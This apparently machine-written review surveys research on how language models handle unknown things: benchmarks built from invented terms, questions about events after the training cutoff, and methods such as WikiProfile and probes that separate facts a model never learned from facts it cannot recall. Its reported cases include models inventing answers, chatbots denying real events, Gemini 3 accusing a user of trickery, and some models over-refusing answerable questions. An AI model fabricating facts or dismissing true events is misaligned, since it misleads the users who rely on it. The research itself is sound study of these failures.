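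Jung and Gonen suggest two reasons why models invented more answers to "What does it mean?" than to "When was it discovered?" The one that fits the results better is that a date has to be specific, while a model can assemble a meaning from anything plausible. Questions about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other concepts leave similar room, and they also led to more invented answers than questions about dates and places did. The other suggestion is that models go along with a question that assumes the thing is real. That can't be the whole explanation, because "When was it discovered?" assumes this at least as firmly as "What does it mean?"

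Hallucination rates varied far more between models than between questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an overall rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%, although they are similar in size. Newer models weren't necessarily better, since Gemma 2 9B, from the previous generation, averaged about 16.5%.

Model size had no consistent effect. When asked where an invented event took place or where to find an invented work, the smallest Qwen 3 model (1.7 billion parameters) made up an answer 33% of the time. The rate fell to 16% at 14 billion parameters, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. On the same questions, the rate was 4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 36% for the 70-billion one. Specialized training gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma made up answers about invented medical terms much less often than the general model (47% against 90%), but a medical and a legal version of Mistral both did worse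 than the original.

It is unclear whether thinking before answering makes models invent more. Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models, which think before they answer, invented more than the others, and they cite AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, which also found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining. But the reasoning models Jung and Gonen tested also differ from the others in other ways. The cleanest comparison is within a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose thinking the user can set to low, medium or high. Asked where an invented term came from, it made up an answer 73% of the time at the low setting and 44% at the medium one. However, the 44% counts only finished answers, and at the medium setting the model finished only a quarter of its answers to these questions before it reached the length limit. At the high setting it finished almost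 none. It answered nearly all the existence questions at both low and medium, and on those questions the rate for terms fell only from 4.1% to 2.4%.

Even a reply that counts as an abstention may contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. They checked these claims online and found that 11 of the 64 replies (17.2%) contained something false or non-existent. For example, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. Such a reply gets full credit because the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model abstained.

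Jung and Gonen also tested whether inventions could stand in for rare real things, which are hard to collect in large numbers. For the rare items, they used real terms and names with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for inventions and rare items had a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between inventions and common items, which had at least 500 matches, was 0.322. A model that often declines questions about inventions will therefore probably decline many about rare things too. This doesn't show that the model treats a particular rare disease as it would an invented one, because some models decline more than others, and that alone would produce a correlation between the averages. Declining is also always right for an invention but can be wrong for a real disease, which the model may well know something about.

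All 21 models in PhantomBench date from 2025 or earlier. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The wide spread between models of the same size and the gap between question types are more likely to hold for newer models than any single rate.

### Other ways to invent a question

Well before PhantomBench, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, created new entities by altering the properties of real ones from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. They described each new entity in the prompt and asked questions about it, so the models were supposed to answer rather than abstain. The models often confused the new entity with the real one it resembled, and did worse when the resemblance was closer. The same confusion could affect tests of abstention, where a model may answer a question about an invented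 entity with facts about the real one it most resembles.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about invented things without describing them, and generated new ones for every run so that no model could have trained on them. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names, producing an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", for example, and checked the results against lists of existing names. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models propose names and a third combine them, because models often recognized their own inventions as fake. They then discarded any name that turned up in a web search.

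GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names as real but only 18.7% of the generated ones. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60.5% and 13.4%. The two sets of names differed in subject as well as method, so either could explain the gap. Latin names may be difficult because so many real species are obscure. A model has good reason to treat an unfamiliar beetle name as real, even though it has no basis for describing the beetle.

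Bang and colleagues also asked the same models questions based on Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13.2% of the invented names, but it also declined 83.1% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o. Much of Llama's good result on invented names therefore comes from a general tendency to refuse, which some scoring methods try to correct for.

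In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 microbe names at four levels of realism. The least realistic consist of two English words, like "Blue Apple", or two Latin ones, like "Corpus magnum". The others attach an invented species to a real genus ("Escherichia phantasmus") or a real species name to an invented genus ("Pseudobacterium coli"). The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three prompt versions also offered "NA", for no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge at most 0.5% of the time, and the worst did so about 65% of the time.

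Those rates look much better than PhantomBench's, but choosing a label is easier than answering an open question. A model that picks "NA" from a list might still invent a habitat for the same microbe when asked where it lives. Münch and colleagues also counted "limited" as a partial hallucination, which is harsh for "Escherichia phantasmus" because models know a good deal about *Escherichia* and the prompt without "NA" gives them no better option.

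### Know2Guess and its four zones

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines invented questions with real ones of varying difficulty. Its 1,200 questions fall into four zones. Zone A covers prominent facts, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, and Zone B covers less prominent ones. Zone C rewrites real questions to make them trickier, for instance by putting a plausible wrong answer first. The model should answer everything in these three zones and decline all 240 questions in Zone D, which come in three types. For three of the nine models tested, the table gives the share of each type that the model declined.

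| Type of Zone D question | Example | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented thing | Who painted the mural "Northern Survey" in Alderport's civic hall? | 87% | 98% | 4% |
| Invented link between plausible things | Who won the Valewick Medal for the radio series "Hollow Protocol"? | 93% | 85% | 0% |
| Missing information | A catalogue names two editors but not the lead editor. Who was the lead editor? | 100% | 100% | 40% |

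The missing-information questions test reading more than memory, since each one states that the answer isn't available. A total score for Zone D therefore slightly overstates how well models recognize unfamiliar things.

Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent model than any in PhantomBench, had the best overall result. It declined 92% of Zone D questions but only 6% of the answerable ones. The older Qwen3-8B declined all of Zone D but also 36% of the answerable questions. The wording of the instructions mattered almost as much as the model. When Meng and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a more compact version of the same instructions, it declined 73% of Zone D instead of 11%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%.

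Qwen3.5-9B declined nearly every invented question but answered almost half of the real ones wrongly. Of the 867 answerable questions in the test set, it got 419 right and 399 wrong, and declined 49. Some of the wrong answers were probably failures of reasoning, because the questions include medical and multi-step problems. Even so, the result counts against using invented questions as a stand-in for real facts that a model doesn't know.

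### Where invented questions go wrong

An exact search can't prove that something doesn't exist. News reports would describe a real accident involving Delta and a train in many ways, and a search for the string "Delta Air train crash" could miss them all. The search is more convincing for a coined word such as "Convulorrhea", because anyone writing about the thing would have to use the word. Even then, a model may have trained on pages that Dolma doesn't contain. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, so that the search would cover the training data of one model. Official lists have gaps too. The database that Bang and colleagues used for animals, plants and bacteria holds about 145,000 records, whereas biologists have named well over a million species. A random combination of two names is unlikely to match one of the missing species, but the check can't rule it out.

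A question's wording can also reveal that its subject is invented. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, without a language model, on the letter sequences and words in their questions. It separated Zone D questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, using clues that included the words "observatory", "composer" and "festival". At its normal threshold, it flagged only 46% of Zone D questions but no answerable ones. A language model could use the same clues to score well without recognizing anything about its own knowledge. PhantomBench may have a similar weakness in its names. Two human raters found its invented names less specific than rare real names (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), although they rated invented and real terms about equally.

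*MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that replaces the real names in documents with fictitious ones, shows how difficult it is to invent a good name. Its instructions forbid ordinary names of people and places, real roots with a suffix added, small edits to famous names, jokes, and nonsense strings. A name that meets these conditions is unlikely to belong to anything real, but the same conditions may make it look unusual.

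It helps to pair each invention with something real of the same type. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does this and then avoids free-form answers altogether. It asks whether an entity $e$ is real or fictional, begins the model's answer with "It is", and reads off the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

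The score is the average of $p(e)$ over the real entities minus its average over the fictional ones. A model biased towards "real" for everything gains nothing, because the subtraction cancels the bias. Pairing real and fictional entities by type prevents the subject matter from revealing which are real, though an odd spelling can still give a fictional one away.

Another difficulty is that readers can often work out what an invented phrase would mean. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase "levamisole dermatitis" would probably take it to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug. PhantomBench's judge accepts this reading if the model presents it as a guess but counts it as a hallucination if the model states it as a definition. This distinction is fair because the user needs to know whether the term is established,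 but the two answers may differ only by the word "probably". Some of the 33.4% for meaning questions must therefore come from sensible readings stated without that word. Inventing a date or a place of discovery is a clearer failure, because the phrase gives no basis for either.

Finally, an invented term is no longer unknown once someone publishes it. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania" that supposedly came from staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then began to describe the condition as real. Because the chatbots had published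 material to draw on by then, their answers showed that they trusted a bad source, which is a different failing from inventing facts about an unfamiliar name.

Publishing test items can also raise scores. "Entermolecule chemistry" now appears in a paper that calls it non-existent, so a model trained on that paper could give the right reply from memory. Inventing new items for each test, as HalluLens does, avoids both problems. Jung and Gonen's method can also produce new items, but each batch requires another search of a very large corpus.

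### Real events after the training cutoff

Events from after the cutoff avoid most of these difficulties. They have ordinary names, journalists have confirmed that they happened, and new ones arrive every day. They also call for a different reply, because a model can't assume that it would have heard of them. To put this in terms of probability, let $c$ be the chance that a model would have learned about a thing if it were real. Suppose that the model finds nothing in memory, as it always would for something that doesn't exist. The odds that the thing is real then become

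$$\text{odds after finding nothing} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - c)$$

For an event after the cutoff, $c$ is zero. The model's lack of information about the event therefore doesn't change the odds, and the right reply is "I can't know".

Forecasting tests confirm that a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The error rose sharply at each model's own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.24, while human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions were no harder in themselves. Asking about older events and telling the model to act as if it didn't know the outcome is not an adequate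 substitute, because the models' forecasts still benefited from what they knew.

A model trained only on very old texts cannot have learned about modern inventions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the ritual use of jade under the Zhou dynasty.

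Some questions about claims made after a model's cutoff can still be answered from earlier knowledge, so "I can't know" can be too cautious. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published after models' cutoffs and found that the models could often settle them from earlier facts, because the claims concerned history or established policy. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model what it knew about recent events and dropped 12 that it reported knowing. The model often said that it could still reject false claims about the other eight from general knowledge. For example, a model can know that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips without having news of its 2024 meeting. For that event, the model reported having no basis for a verdict on only 17% of the claims, compared with 55% to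 63% for four others, including the Paris Olympics.

Careful selection reduces the problem. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) takes true claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" portal and keeps only those that postdate the cutoff of every model tested. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. They removed questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They wanted questions like who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

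The question in that example contains a date, so a model can decline it by comparing the date with the cutoff in its instructions. To decline a question about when the actor Adan Canto died, which contains no date, the model has to detect that it has no record of his death. A test of whether models recognize unfamiliar events needs undated questions like this one.

### Models that misjudge their own cutoff

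To identify an event as too recent, a model needs a rough estimate of when its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues compared the cutoff date the developer stated, the date the model gave, and a date they measured from the model's answers to the news questions. They measured it with an algorithm that finds where the average score drops abruptly. Some models had two such drops, possibly because of separate training phases.

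| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured cutoff | Share declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
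| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

All of these models except GPT-4o gave an earlier cutoff than their developers did. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a period long after it ends, so the training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff. Another possible reason for GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 is that the internet is full of replies from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model with that cutoff.

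The models did not behave according to the cutoff dates they stated. GPT-OSS-120B put its cutoff in 2021 but declined only 6% of the questions about events up to September 2023, and 32% of those about later events. It understated how recent its knowledge was, yet answered too many questions about events it could not have learned about. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the measured dates can also be too early, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events may decline some that it could answer.

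A language model may not consistently treat the same year as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked models for the current year directly, and they gave them fragments such as "In 2019 there" to see which verb they would use next. They took the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were" as the model's implied present. In 13 models without conversational training, this year fell within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, the models' direct answers changed to match it 94.6% of the time, but the switch between tenses moved to the new year only 1.7% of the time. Developers often put today's date in a model's instructions, and this result suggests that the date may not affect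 everything the model does that depends on time. The researchers didn't test whether the mismatch makes models deny recent events.

### Denying events that happened

Models sometimes deny events that they cannot have learned about. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

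*Wired* attributed the errors to the models' training cutoffs. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When the magazine's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in between. They conclude that the system had failed to search the first time. That explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the event. Even with no search results and a September 2024 cutoff, ChatGPT could have replied that it couldn't know.

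Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without internet access. The model's training data ended in 2024, and when Karpathy said that the year was 2025, its replies accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could look things up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by a newsletter writer, describes a less obvious error of the same kind. The writer asked Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI, and a summary of the model's thinking showed that it was treating the text as "a purely fictional scenario". The model still edited the text, so someone who read only the result might not have noticed the error.

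Such mistakes can also remove true information before anyone sees it. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes an AI agent that sorted news for a small company and flagged a two-day-old announcement from Anthropic as a probable hallucination. Anthropic's website confirmed that the announcement was real. This is one company's account of one error, but wrongful denials like this are easy to miss because they look like healthy scepticism.

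Asking a model to be more careful may not help. *FutureBench* (2026) asked models about events after their cutoffs. Without any text to draw on, their accuracy was 1.3% to 10.0%. The paper then supplied passages containing either the true answer or a false one, and tried a prompt that asked the models to check them. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 adopted fewer false answers, but almost always by abstaining, and its accuracy on the true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. GPT-5.1 hardly changed and still adopted more than 91% of the false answers. Neither model could check a claim about an event it had never learned of, so the prompt could only change how readily it accepted the passages.

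Most of the evidence on wrongful denial consists of single cases like these, which show that it happens but not how often. Questions about events after the cutoff could show how often if graders counted "I can't know" and "that didn't happen" separately. LLMLagBench doesn't separate them, and its grader can give a denial a high score. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about the date of George Foreman's death, March 21, 2025. A model that replied that Foreman was still alive as of 2025 could score well because the statement sounded reasonable.

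## Telling a fact that was never learned from one that cannot be recalled

When testers ask about an invented term or an event after the training cutoff, they can be fairly sure that the model hasn't stored the answer. If the model fails on a real fact from before the cutoff, such as Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk, it may never have learned the fact or may be unable to recall it. Testers have to test for the same fact in other ways to find out which.

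These further attempts can show that the model has stored the fact, if it names Oasis in some other context and didn't just guess. They can't show that the fact is missing, because even after a hundred failures the next context might still work. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, repeat each question under a set of rewordings, instructions and sampling settings. They point out that enlarging the set can move a fact from "inaccessible" to "accessible" but never back, so their count of inaccessible facts is an upper bound.

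Repeating the same question helps less than one might expect. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row. A thousand straight failures make a success rate above 0.3% unlikely, but only for that wording of the question. Testers can show more firmly that a fact was never learned if they control the training data, but then they have to train the model themselves.

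*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge from those it gives despite having it. Errors of the second kind were common, and different models made them on different questions. A tester therefore needs to sort the facts separately for each model.

### Ten questions about one fact

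Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it cannot recall, using only the model's answers, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

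Two of the ten questions restore the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. One gives the page's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has the model continue it. The other gives much the same text and then asks for the bassist's name. Another four questions omit this context. Two are direct, naming the band and asking for the bassist, and two are reverse, naming the bassist and asking for the band. Each kind has a formal and a conversational wording. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of those four.

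The model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. If $c$ of them are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade for question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. Let $E$ be the two questions with context and $Q$ the four open questions without it. Then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E$$

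$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

The encoding test doesn't allow thinking, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it hasn't stored. The model answers the other four questions both with and without thinking.

Suppose a model produced the following invented results for Love and Money.

| Question | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|
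| Continue the page's text | 7 of 8 | not tested |
| Name the bassist after reading the text | 8 of 8 | not tested |
| Name the bassist (formal wording) | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Name the bassist (conversational wording) | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Name the band (formal wording) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Name the band (conversational wording) | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

This model encodes the fact. Without thinking, it fails both reverse questions and so doesn't count as knowing the fact, but with thinking it passes all four questions. WikiProfile classifies this as "recall with thinking". One fewer correct answer in the last row would have lowered the model's grade there to exactly 0.5 and made the fact a "recall failure". If only three of its eight answers to each question with context had been correct, the fact would have counted as not encoded, and the profile would have been "inference without encoding".

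The table below gives all five profiles and the percentage of facts in each for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
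| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

### Stored but out of reach

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models when Calderon and colleagues tested them, encode 95% to 98% of the facts. They encode but fail to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answer without thinking, and 11% to 12% even with thinking.

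GPT-5 encodes about three quarters of the facts that it doesn't know even with thinking, and for Gemini 3 Pro the proportion is 87%. If either model replied "I have no record of that" about one of these facts, the reply would usually be false, and "I can't recall that" would be more accurate. The smallest Gemma model encodes only 13% of the facts it doesn't know, so "I have no record of that" would usually be true. Larger Gemma models store much more, but the share of recall failures also rises, from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion.

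Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. For large models and subjects that have a Wikipedia page, recall now seems to be the bigger problem.

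Reverse questions are also harder. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", and named this the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Part of this gap could come from the encoding test, whose questions have the same answers as the direct ones and so might select facts that are easier to recall when asked directly. But the gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models didn't encode.

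The gap doesn't appear in multiple-choice questions, which test recognition. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. But a model can also find the right option by elimination. The options for Love and Money's bassist are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were members of Friends Again, so a model that knows that band's line-up can rule them out. When the question asks for the band instead, one of the options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. Recognition is therefore weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact than an answer the model produces itself.

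### How far to trust the profiles

The definition of "known" is strict, so a user who asks one direct question will get the right answer more often than the profiles suggest. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, but all four questions for only about 65%.

Chance can also produce apparent recall failures. Suppose a model answered every question about a fact correctly 60% of the time, whether or not it saw the original context. Passing a question requires at least five right answers out of eight, so the model would pass any given question 59% of the time. If the questions were independent, it would pass at least one of the two questions with context 84% of the time, but all four of the others only 12% of the time. WikiProfile would then classify the fact as encoded but not known in 73% of cases.

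This could be a serious problem if models got many facts right only some of the time. But when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be correct, the frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts. These models must usually be almost certain to succeed in context, so chance can't explain most of the drop without context. At every threshold they tried, more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. The profile of a single fact is still less reliable than the totals.

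Success in context also may not prove that a model has stored a fact. The restored text about Love and Money gives the band's city, year and style, and names its other founders. It doesn't contain the answer, but in other cases such details could let a model guess it. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess, and they seem to have mostly succeeded, since Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts when given the same clues. A larger model can use clues better, so guessing could succeed more often than that. A better check would be to run the encoding test on facts that a model can't have learned, such as ones from after its cutoff, and count how many it appears to encode.

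The test can also miss facts that a model has stored. It uses only two contexts for each fact, and the model may have learned the fact from a page other than the one Calderon and colleagues used. If a model fails the encoding test but can answer the question only with thinking, the test may have missed the stored fact, or the model may have inferred the answer. For example, a model could infer that the answer is the Boardwalk by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. WikiProfile can't distinguish between these explanations, although the "inference without encoding" profile is rare in the strongest models.

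Studies disagree about how much a question's wording matters. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia. In 62% of the cases where a model first answered wrongly, it answered correctly under at least one of the other conditions.

Both results can be true, because two wordings may succeed equally often on different facts. If, out of 100 facts, one wording works for facts 1 to 60 and another works for facts 41 to 100, both score 60%, although only 20 facts can be recalled with either wording. The two studies also use different standards of proof. Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible after a single correct answer, and the median share of rewordings that worked was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model with a success rate that low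 on a question would fail it under WikiProfile's standard. Some of the 62% may therefore be lucky guesses, and WikiProfile probably misses some facts that a model has stored weakly.

Wording can matter far more when a prompt contains a false statement. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models false statements, such as that Poland's capital is London, and then asked for the capital. Replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the real capital by up to 95 percentage points. A model may therefore fail to give a fact it easily recalls in other circumstances when a user's question includes a mistaken detail.

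Finally, WikiProfile covers only facts from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in their training data. The finding that frontier models encode nearly everything applies to facts of that kind, and isn't evidence that a model has stored the name of a village choir's conductor. For subjects that obscure, "I have no record of that" may usually be true.

### Right answers that a model never gives

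A model's internal state can contain evidence of a fact that its answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

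The value of $K$ depends on how one scores the answers. The score can be the probability that the model would generate the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. Both rely only on the model's output. A third method scores answers with a probe that takes the model's activations as input and was trained on other questions. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than any output-based method, the model has hidden knowledge in this sense.

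One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
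| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers first. With only four wrong answers, a random ranking would do this once in 15 times, so the example mainly illustrates the method. Stronger evidence comes from about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all three models and for all four types of question, the probe gave a higher $K$ than any score based on output. The relative improvement averaged 40% but varied widely between models (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

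Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe scored it above every wrong answer. If the model had replied "I don't know" to one of these questions, a tester who sampled another thousand answers would probably have concluded that the model had never learned the fact.

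Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The probe could therefore pick out many right answers that these models did not produce in repeated sampling.

It is less clear that a high ranking amounts to knowing a fact. A probe may have learned to recognize plausible manufacturers or authors, as well as the one the model associates with the subject. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing several answers to the same question instead of judging each answer separately. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used one wording per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models would recall some of this hidden knowledge in the right context. Running WikiProfile's encoding questions on the facts that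 only the probe detected could test this.

### How thinking helps recall

In WikiProfile, models trained to think before answering use thinking to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they encode but don't know directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they don't encode. This difference suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts. Thinking also helps most where direct recall is weakest. In GPT-5, it raises recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduces the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

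In the models trained to think, thinking also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers could improve these results by making at least one answer more likely to be right, but variety alone wouldn't make the models correct more consistently. The Gemma 3 models had no such training, and Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. They became more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right consistently.

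In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with simple facts that require no reasoning. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated sentence contains no information about the answer, so the extra computation itself must help. On the first set, however, the benefit declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

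The content of the thinking also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from such lists, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. The related facts seem to provide context that helps the model recall the answer, much as WikiProfile does when it restores the text of a page.

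The model can also invent these related facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Because hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question, and the attempts containing false facts were still less accurate. Longer thinking may therefore help a model recall the answer, or lead it to a wrong one through invented facts.

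Calderon and colleagues compare recall through thinking to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but can't produce it until a related thought brings it back. In both cases, further effort can retrieve something already stored. The comparison doesn't extend to the person's feeling that the word is close. WikiProfile doesn't test whether a model can tell, before it starts thinking, that it would recall the fact.

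### Offering candidates or asking for everything

Testers can also make recall easier by limiting what the model may say. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, forced models to choose their answers from a list of names in a knowledge base. For a question about a metro station's owner, the list also contained the owners of other things. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 32.3% to 46.0% on general-knowledge questions, and from 8.7% to 32.0% on more specialized ones. The score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.

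Better recall explains only part of the improvement. Only exact matches counted as correct, so an unrestricted model that said the Washington Square Arch was made of "marble" scored nothing because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". The list supplies the exact wording, but it also includes the right answer, so the task becomes a kind of recognition. The model also can't answer "I don't know", because it has to generate at least one name from the list. The method is useful for finding facts that ordinary scoring misses, but it can't show whether a model would have been right to decline.

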